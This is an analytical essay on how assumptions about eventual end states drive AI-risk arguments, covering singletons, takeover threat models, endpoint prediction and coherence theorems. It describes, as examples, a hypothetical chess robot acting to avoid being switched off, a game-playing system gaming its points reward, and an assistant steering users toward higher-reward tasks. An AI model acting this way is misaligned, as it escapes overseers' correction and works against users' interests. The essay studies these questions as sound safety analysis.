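# How assumptions about eventual end states drive conclusions in AI risk arguments

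## What is an end-state assumption?

An end-state assumption is a claim about the condition that AI systems, or the world around them, will eventually settle into, whatever route they take. Many arguments about the dangers of AI start from one. For example, a writer might assume that a single system will end up controlling everything, or that competition will eventually eliminate whatever does not help competitors win, and reason back from there to how worried people should be now. A path claim is about the order, speed, or manner of events before things settle. Examples include claims about which company will build the most capable system first and whether a small accident will give warning of a larger one.

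A cup of hot coffee shows the difference between predicting an end state and predicting the path to it. Anybody can predict that the coffee will end up at room temperature. Predicting when is harder, because that depends on the cup, the draught and whether someone stirs. Either prediction can also fail without the other. A physicist might forecast the coffee's temperature over the first ten minutes to within a degree and still get the end state wrong because the owner later microwaved it.

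In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation about AI with someone who builds it at one of the big laboratories. He expected humanity to lose power permanently to a ruling AI, with luck a benevolent one. Once superintelligence exists (AI far more capable than any human), he said, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go." He was describing an end state, without a date or a mechanism. Teslo also found people in San Francisco discussing recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable next one, as perhaps only a few months away. That is a path claim. The lab worker's forecast could still be right if self-improvement came twenty years later than they expect, and people could remain in charge even if it came on time.

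Optimists rely on end states too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker's case that no single player will ever pull far ahead of the others. The speaker argues that AI progress is exponential but won't become infinite at a finite date, and that open-source releases and competition keep everyone's capabilities close to equilibrium. The argument is reassuring only because it assumes this equilibrium, which needs as much support as any pessimistic end state.

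### The vocabulary

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can fail in ordinary ways. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game from a reward for in-game points. Steering in circles kept earning points, so the system did that and did not win the race.

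An agent is coherent if its choices fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives a standard illustration of incoherence: a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving in a circle, using up time and energy to end up no better off. The opposite extreme is the expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Philosophers dispute whether greater capability pushes AI systems towards that ideal, and how far the mathematical results known as coherence theorems support the idea that it does.

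The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. The alternative is a lasting multipolar order, in which several actors hold comparable power.

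An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2009) similarly writes of the complete and irreversible destruction of humanity's future. A war that killed a billion people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in this sense if the survivors rebuilt. The definition therefore includes an end state, so an argument for existential risk can't rest on path claims alone. It must also give a reason why the loss would never be reversed.

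### Four claims inside one argument

"AI will end up in control, and that will be a disaster" sounds like a single thought. It contains at least four:

- Convergence: things tend towards state X from many different starting points.
- Arrival: X comes soon enough to matter.
- Permanence: X lasts once it is here.
- Value: X is bad.

The coffee argument depends on four assumptions: the cup cools towards room temperature, it gets there before anyone drinks it, nobody reheats it, and cold coffee is worse than hot. People who like iced coffee accept the first three but not the last, so they reject the conclusion.

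Bostrom's note on singletons separates claims about convergence, arrival, permanence and value unusually well. Its "singleton hypothesis" is a convergence claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom judged this more likely true than not, and pointed to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The hypothesis gives no arrival date beyond "eventually". Bostrom was more tentative about permanence, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. Singletons could also be good, bad or neutral, so a reader can accept the hypothesis without being alarmed. A good one could end arms races, but a bad one would bring down the whole civilisation with it, because no healthier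 state would be left outside to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as an example to its reformers.

An argument can fail at any of the four points, and critics have criticised different ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges *convergence*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. The paper concludes that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish the version that arguments for existential risk rely on. Bales and colleagues raise the related worry that even if power is useful for a wide variety of possible goals, it may not be useful for the goals that future systems will actually have, since those may not be typical.

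*Arrival* often depends on speed. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers whether competition will select for beings that care only about reproducing and producing. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature, so selection on biological people is hardly urgent. But Bostrom also considers uploads, human minds copied into computers, which could duplicate themselves almost instantly and double their numbers in days. For them the evolutionary long run "may actually be quite short". Selection pushes in the same direction in both cases, but only selection on uploads should worry people alive today.

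The *permanence* claim can be put in a formula. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the probability of an existential outcome that comes by way of some specified catastrophe as

p_cat × (1 − Q_cat)

Here p_cat is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q_cat is the probability that humanity escapes the existential outcome after the catastrophe. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the chance of escape is 90 per cent, the existential risk from the catastrophe is 2 per cent. Someone who assumes the same chance of catastrophe but only a 10 per cent chance of escape gets 18 per cent. The total risk also includes a second term for existential outcomes that occur without the catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human agency. Refuting one argument removes only its contribution to the total.

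Disagreement about *value* is easy to overlook because people who disagree about it often agree on the rest of the assumption. Teslo and the lab worker are discussing the same future, permanent rule by a benevolent AI. The lab worker regards it as much better than everyone dying, and Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco consider it one of the better outcomes available. Teslo objects that it leaves little room for human self-determination, a disagreement that better forecasting would not settle.

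The conclusion needs all four claims, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. A person who is 80 per cent confident of each claim, given the ones before it, should be about 41 per cent confident of the conclusion (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Someone can therefore find every step plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion. But 41 per cent is still a very high probability for a disaster, so the calculation does not support dismissing the risk.

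### Three families of argument

The oldest worry in the AI literature is one powerful AI with the wrong goals. In this account, capable systems come to pursue goals coherently, and nearly any goal gives them reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. One of them, or a group acting together, then gains enough power to override people permanently.

Other writers expect no winner and fear competition among many actors. Companies, states or AI systems that spend effort on anything besides competing lose ground to those that do not, and the world moves in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

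The most recent concern is that people will no longer be needed. Economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. If AI ends that dependence, people may lose their influence step by step without any takeover, a process called gradual disempowerment.

These worries cannot all describe the same future, and their remedies conflict. The first ends in disaster, with a singleton run by a misaligned AI. Yet in his 2004 essay, Bostrom recommends a good singleton as the only way to control runaway competition. Someone unsure which end state is coming can easily back a policy that protects against one and hastens another.

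### How the idea developed

The economist Robin Hanson made an early and unusually explicit argument of this type in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to predict how interstellar colonists would behave without knowing what they would want. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed star systems, and that the process has run for a very long time. The colonists at the frontier are then those who can sustain the highest average speed. Let x be the distance a colony ship travels, T the time from founding one colony to founding the next, and G the expected number of ships from each colony that survive the trip. Behaviour at the frontier is whatever maximises x/T while keeping G at 1 or above. This result doesn't depend on what the first colonists wanted, because colonies that stop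 to pursue other goals, such as building cathedrals, fall behind the frontier.

Hanson added that these were not the only reasonable assumptions. *Space races*, a later paper, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. In a model of long-range colonisation there are few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

In a 2004 essay, Bostrom applied the same reasoning to two scenarios. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because that is efficient, until society is rich and technologically advanced but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers are still conscious, but the fittest way of life is unending drudgery, with no room for humour, love, games or art. Bostrom did not predict either, and wrote that there was no strong reason for or against treating them as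 the default. But if they are the default, Bostrom argued, only a singleton could avert them, because any smaller power that restrained itself would lose out to rivals that did not. In the note on singletons, which a philosophy journal published in 2006, Bostrom then defined the term and asked whether a singleton was likely to come about anyway.

Omohundro assumed an end state for the AI itself rather than for the world. In a talk in March 2008, Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its design, would "converge on a particular architecture" through learning and self-improvement, and that the limit of this process was the rational agent of economic theory. The example was a robot built to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so being switched off is very bad by its own standards, and it will act to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro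 2007), the paper behind the talk, published in conference proceedings in 2008, makes a slightly weaker claim. It defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Under that definition, the end state is a default that careful designers might avoid, and later arguments have often depended on how much care that would take.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described in detail a mechanism that could bring about the end state soon rather than in the distant future. As Bales and colleagues summarise it, the speed of AI progress depends on the amount and quality of the effort put into improving AI, and on how hard AI is to improve. Once AI systems provide most of that effort, each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next, and Bostrom expected rapid improvement from there.

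Since 2025 there have also been workshops on the subject, under the name "post-AGI civilizational equilibria". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can do, and an equilibrium is a condition that sustains itself. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) names David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit as the organisers of the first workshop, held on 14 July 2025. Their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which positive equilibria are stable, "if any", whether future civilisations could settle into several quite different conditions, and what evidence could show which way the world is heading.

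The opening keynote considered agents like Hanson's colonists. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "Locusts", agents that would use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. Two other speakers disagreed about convergence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can pressure states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which an equilibrium can preserve citizens' welfare if only two states compete. Duvenaud came away thinking nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests survive AGI, and he wished the organisers had pushed speakers for more precise hypotheses.

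The second workshop met in San Diego on 3 December 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, stated two assumptions, that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it, and then asked what comes next. These assumptions set aside the worry about an AI with the wrong goals and leave competition and human redundancy as the problems to solve. The organisers scheduled the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked how political systems could adapt to a world where humans are "no longer necessary", and whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that give nobody a competitive edge.

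## When is an outcome easier to predict than the path to it?

Asking where the world will settle is useful only if people can answer without knowing how it will get there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can do this for AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

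### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares use "hard call" for a prediction that depends on details nobody can know, and "easy call" for one that comes out the same almost whatever the details are. Quirk's review of their book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. In the first, nobody knows which numbers you will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which numbers will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. In the second, an ice cube in hot water is sure to melt.

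It is usually hard to predict when something will happen. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, points out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. In 1901, Wilbur Wright gloomily predicted that flight would take a thousand years. In 1903, the *New York Times* suggested one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Forecasts for AI have also changed a lot. On the prediction site Metaculus, the community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023.

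The same reasoning explains why Yudkowsky and Soares devote a third of the book to a story about an AI takeover while denying that it is a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that each step may look plausible, but that a few steps are enough to make the whole sequence very unlikely. The ending can still be likely if most other stories end the same way. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they say their easy calls cover "a narrow range of topics", and they don't claim a general ability to predict the future.

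Their favourite illustration is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it would beat you. Yudkowsky made the same argument years earlier about the world champion Garry Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence*. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* generalizes the argument to say that as an agent gets smarter, observers should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

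You can predict that Stockfish will beat you at chess without predicting its moves, which can seem paradoxical because the moves determine who wins. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in a footnote to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that knowing the rules of chess isn't the same as knowing everything that follows from them. A stronger player knows more of what follows. If Stockfish makes a move that looks strange to you, you have probably missed something, so the surprise should make you more confident that you are losing.

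### Is this outcome one of the predictable ones?

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published on 29 May 2024, set out MIRI's aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected to the forecast behind this aim. He understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent without a global pause, while his own estimate was below 20 per cent. He called Yudkowsky's claim that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points a "cop-out", arguing that the more distant future is usually harder to predict.

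One commenter replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. As a critic in the thread pointed out, this is a poor comparison because climate is an average and weather is a single event. The climate of 2100 is not generally easier to predict than the climate of 2040.

Other replies gave better examples. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can tell when it will decay, but the chance of it surviving for an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when they can barely observe the intermediate stages. Another commenter cited a projection that a major Atlantic current system would collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the median date. If we loosely treat those dates as probabilities, we can be more certain of the current's state in 2100 than in 2040.

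A sceptic in the discussion granted that such cases exist, and said that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a particular equilibrium. But the sceptic argued that nobody had given a comparable reason to expect one specific equilibrium after AGI, whatever route the technology took, and that even a predictable equilibrium need not be one in which everybody dies. This seems right. The atom shows that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the paths to them, but people still dispute whether AI is like the atom in this respect.

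One commenter observed that Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly centuries before anyone could, because birds already did. His forecast did not depend on having the right design, and engineers later abandoned the birdlike wings of early designs. The commenter reasoned similarly about superintelligence, arguing that human brains prove intelligence is possible and that it would be an odd coincidence if they had reached its upper limit. The alchemists who promised eternal life had no such working example.

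Leonardo predicted that people would fly, but not whether flying would be good or bad for them. Someone in 1900 who foresaw the aeroplane would still have had to guess at uses such as air mail and bombing. Likewise, the existence of human brains is good evidence that people could eventually build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about what would happen next. The sceptic accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, and rejected only the inference from there to a probability of doom above 80 per cent. Quirk similarly agrees that AI will greatly exceed human minds and could defeat humanity, but doubts that it will certainly choose to.

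In another exchange, one commenter expected a sound theory of doom to make at least some predictions about the period before it, just as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually predict where it will be next month, even without knowing its colour. Another replied that a correct theory might not give dates, and that clear warning signs might not appear until it was too late to act. The asteroid example shows that someone who knows an endpoint can often predict some of the path, though how to test a claim about the end state is a separate problem.

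### What the chess example assumes

Stockfish's opponents know that its programmers gave it the goal of winning, but a superintelligence's goal is in doubt. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as minds get better at prediction, their predictions converge, but their goals need not. Two minds that become very good at predicting the colour of the sky will agree, because there is only one right answer. Two equally brilliant generals can still fight on opposite sides. The Stockfish example therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants, but does not show what it would want.

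To get from there to extinction, they need a further premise: nearly everything an AI might come to want is bad for people. If training picked an AI's goals almost at random from a vast range, and only a few of them left room for humanity, a good result would be like winning the lottery. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that training shapes an AI's values directly and fairly predictably, much as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably come to condemn it too. If they are right, developers have a good deal of influence over what an AI ends up wanting.

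Chess also has known rules, and under them the more skilled player usually wins. In noughts and crosses, though, the best player can only draw against a careful child. Even in chess, Stockfish could not win with only a king, since a lone king can't deliver checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real world's unknown rules would favour the smarter side. In a passage Quirk quotes, they expect a superintelligence to attack with technology people didn't think possible, and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. This is a serious argument, but it rests on claims about technology and resources. The chess result alone can't show whether the world is more like chess or noughts and crosses.

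Finally, chess has two players and at most one winner. The sceptic in the MIRI discussion asked why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, why the contest should be zero-sum, and whether an AI would want to win. The sceptic also asked what winning means. It could mean that an AI ends up with more resources than people or that it kills everyone, and the second may be hard to forecast even if the first is easy.

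Yudkowsky and Soares note that Stockfish will checkmate a human opponent whatever the human tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". MIRI's strategy asks governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning agreements and controls that would let them halt dangerous AI development. As the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* indicates, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about AI is also conditional. They predict that humanity will die out if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

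### A model of endpoint prediction

In the sound examples, only a few endpoints are possible, or only a few matter. A lottery has millions of possible results, but the buyer cares only about winning or losing. Once the system reaches an endpoint, it stays there, as a decayed atom doesn't spontaneously reassemble. The forces acting on the system also don't change over time. The atom's half-life stays at one minute however long the atom has existed.

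A small model shows what each condition contributes. Suppose the world is now contested, meaning that its long-run future is still open. It can move into a good absorbing state at 1 per cent a year or a bad one at 2 per cent a year. An absorbing state is one that the world never leaves once it enters. These rates, and all the others below, are illustrative. They are continuous and constant, so the chance of a move in any very short period is the rate times the period's length.

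Call the good rate g, the bad rate b and the number of years t. Then:

P(still contested after t years) = e^(−(g + b)t)

P(bad state within t years) = b/(g + b) × (1 − e^(−(g + b)t))

As t grows, the exponential term approaches zero, so the eventual chance of the bad state is b/(g + b) = 0.02/0.03, or 2/3. Within 20 years the chance is only 2/3 × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 30 per cent. The good state has about a 15 per cent chance of arriving in that time, leaving a 55 per cent chance that the world is still contested.

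The eventual chance of the bad state depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were ten times lower, the 20-year chance of the bad state would be about 4 per cent, and if both were twice as high, it would be about 47 per cent, but the eventual chance would be 2/3 in either case. So Yudkowsky and Soares's general principle is sound, at least in a world like this one, because someone could know the odds of the eventual outcome without knowing when it would happen.

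Those odds also depend on which end states the forecaster considers possible. If there is a third absorbing state, a stable multipolar order, which the world enters at 3 per cent a year, the eventual chance of the bad state falls from 2/3 to 0.02/0.06, or 1/3. The world still enters the bad state at 2 per cent a year, but the forecaster no longer assumes that it must end up in one of the original two states.

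| Illustrative model | Bad state within 20 years | Within 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad states only | 30% | 63% | 67% |
| Stable multipolar order added | 23% | 33% | 33% |
| Multipolar order added, but it breaks down at 1% a year | 24% | 42% | 67% |

Adding the multipolar order halves the eventual risk but lowers the 20-year risk by only seven percentage points. Two people who disagree sharply about humanity's eventual fate may therefore disagree much less about the next two decades.

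### What happens when the conditions fail

In the last row of the table, the multipolar order can break down and return the world to its contested state. Even at 1 per cent a year, this eventually cancels the whole benefit, because after each breakdown the world can again enter the good or bad state, and the bad one is still twice as likely. The multipolar order does delay the bad state, which has a 42 per cent chance of arriving within a century rather than 63 per cent. But anyone who cites a balance of power as a reason for long-run optimism has to argue both that it would form and that it would last.

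Adding an exit from the bad state has the opposite effect. In the version with two endings, if the world can escape from the bad state into the contested one at a rate of 1 per cent a year and the good state is still permanent, the world is certain to reach the good state eventually. The long-run chance of being in the bad state drops from 2/3 to zero, but the world spends an average of 200 years there first. If the world can also leave the good state at 1 per cent a year, it never settles permanently in either. In the long run, it spends about half its time in the bad state, a quarter in the good one and a quarter in the contested one.

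The eventual outcome is also harder to predict when the rates change. Suppose the first 20 years go as in the original model, and then better safety methods cut the bad rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The eventual chance of the bad state falls to about 48 per cent. If AI instead becomes powerful enough to raise the bad rate to 20 per cent, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. Nobody could tell these two worlds apart from the early rates alone, because the rates are identical for the first 20 years. If both rates instead halve every ten years from the start, there is a 65 per cent chance that the world never settles, and the eventual chance of the bad state is only 23 per cent.

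Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with their critics is about how these rates would change. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. During that period, developers could find and fix faults, as they have over successive versions of chatbots, and the bad rate would fall.

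Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive test comes only once an AI is strong enough to win. In passages quoted by Quirk, they say that engineers can experiment before that point, but that their methods must already work after it. According to Barnett and colleagues, their online material compares AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their captors once fully grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, because dragons don't exist. A review in Lawfare lists three open questions that the risk of extinction depends on, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. If early experience with weaker systems can change the odds later, predicting the endpoint requires knowing something about the path.

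## Does greater capability force an AI to pursue goals coherently?

Every move the chess engine Stockfish makes serves a single goal. Arguments about one powerful AI with the wrong goals assume that any sufficiently capable system will end up similarly single-minded. The main theoretical argument for this assumption comes from economics and starts with a way to take an agent's money without deceiving it.

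### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it likes. It starts with C and 10 units. A trader offers it B in exchange for C, then A for B, then C for A. The agent pays 1 unit each time, so it finishes the cycle holding C again, with 7 units left. The trader can repeat this cycle, which decision theorists call a money pump, until the money is gone.

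The agent got something it preferred at every step, yet it would have done better to refuse every offer. It followed what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C, and doesn't also rank C above A, doesn't have this problem. The trader can sell it B and then A for 2 units in total, but after that the agent has its favourite and will pay for nothing else.

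### The utility theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that choose between lotteries. A lottery here is any option whose outcomes have known probabilities, including an option with only one possible outcome. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
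- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both options carry the same added chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will swap a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and keep Y when that chance is low enough.

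An agent satisfies all four if and only if someone could give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, that is

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. If an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to carrots, we can set the utility of an apple at 1 and a carrot at 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent will find some gamble between an apple and a carrot exactly as attractive as a banana. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of an apple, a banana has a utility of 0.7. An observer can then use these utilities to predict choices the agent has never faced. For example, a 50 per cent chance of a banana, with a carrot otherwise, has a utility of 0.35, so the agent would prefer a 40 per cent chance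 of an apple, with a carrot otherwise, which has a utility of 0.4.

The agent does not have to do this arithmetic, only to choose as if it did. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that the theorem does not mention exploitation or loss. The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, and gives no reason to expect that an AI will satisfy them.

### From the theorem to a forecast

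Money pumps were supposed to show why a more capable AI would pursue goals coherently. Thornley traces the idea to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive the expected utility theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Yudkowsky developed it further. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he asks why an AI would care which theory of choice is popular with academics. His answer is that a large family of theorems all point to expected utility, and that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit it must be giving up things it wants and getting nothing in return.

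Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lays the argument out in roughly these steps:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be open to such losses.
3. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps people predict what it will do.

The second step has some appeal because developers work hard to make their systems competent, customers drop the less capable ones, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. A system that pays three times to end up where it started looks incompetent, so these pressures should remove the fault. Bales notes that Yudkowsky's view is more nuanced than the four steps. In one version of it, the AI need only look coherent to the people who deal with it.

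### Does everything maximise something?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah challenged the last step by arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a "situation" includes the whole history of the world so far. Because such a function exists for everything an AI could do, saying only that an AI maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

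Even an agent that seems to be the victim of a money pump can be described as having coherent preferences. Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. Perhaps it wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. Grace (2021) gives a more familiar example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been exploited, even though they end up where they started with less money.

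Grace nevertheless thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take it to. It shows that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but forecasting requires judging which behaviour is likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences, not just on what it does. In Grace's example, an automated assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, and then a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you had at $5. Someone could invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant is trying to get you a good membership and save you money, it is failing, and the assistant, its maker or you will have a reason to correct it.

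Grace guesses that an agent corrected in this way will usually resemble its old self, with less waste. If it used to value a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of swaps. An agent that wastes less also pursues its existing aims more forcefully, so Grace expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

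This is a good reply for systems that already have something like preferences about outcomes. Grace concedes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to systems without them. Shah took a similar position in a later exchange under Thornley's essay, saying that coherence theorems alone aren't enough to argue for AI risk because one must first argue that the AI will have goals, though there are plausible arguments that it will.

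### Can an agent decline to compare?

Thornley challenges the assumption of completeness. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, as you would be between two pots containing $10 each, adding a dollar to one option would make you prefer it. But you may still have no preference after someone adds a dollar to the egg, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so it is not an expected utility maximiser.

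Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with a money pump for gaps. You have the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers you the album for both, and you accept, since you don't prefer what you have. They then offer you the egg alone for the album, and you accept again, which leaves you a dollar worse off. But your preferences didn't force you to accept either offer. Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent following the policy avoids every money pump for completeness and never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can plan ahead.

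Shah objected mostly to Thornley's title. As a counterexample, Shah proved a small theorem: if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap has already compared everything. By the end they agreed on the mathematical point that avoiding dominated strategies does not, without further assumptions, make an agent an expected utility maximiser. Bales is less convinced by Thornley, and suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, regardless of its internal workings.

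Thornley's policy shows that an agent can safely have gaps, but not that AI systems will have them. Current training methods may discourage them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers generally collect human preferences for training by making people pick one of two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. Such data gives a system no examples of gaps to learn from.

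Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers might also create preferential gaps on purpose. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for writing a summary and 2 for finding a difficult proof, and wants the highest total over all its work. It then has a reason to talk its user into asking for summaries. An assistant could instead compare outcomes only when the user's requests are the same, and have a preferential gap whenever they differ. It would do each job as well as it could without trying to influence which job came next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to engineer this at scale.

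### The price of consistency

Bales doubts the argument's first two steps. Nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some dreaded outcome, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it. That is odd, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss.

Even where money pumps exist, protection against them may not help an agent much. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. Most real exploitation works in other ways. Fraudsters lie, well-informed investors profit from ignorant ones, and powerful states make threats. An AI that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to all of these.

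Making an AI more consistent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about finance, which might protect its money better. Full consistency can also require an impractical amount of computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, because the ideal agent must update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that an agent can make fully rational choices in a reasonable time with some simple utility functions, but not with a large class of others.

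An AI with circular preferences might not want a more consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that avoids the cycle by preferring A to C. The successor will give up resources to replace C with A, which the original AI considers worse.

Bales also points to company boards, which often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob in the order X, Y, Z, and Carol in the order Y, Z, X. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Companies face fierce competition and still keep majority voting, presumably because rivals seldom exploit such cycles or because voting has benefits that outweigh the risk.

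A defender can make the weaker claim that capable AI will be approximately coherent, which Bales thinks is plausible. An AI could use a simplified picture of the world, or be consistent mainly in situations that it often meets and those in which somebody is likely to exploit it. Making AI competent would then push it closer to expected utility maximisation, though not necessarily very close. Early tests fit this view. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a study which found that language models widely violate the four axioms, but do so less when they reason for longer.

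### Coherent about what?

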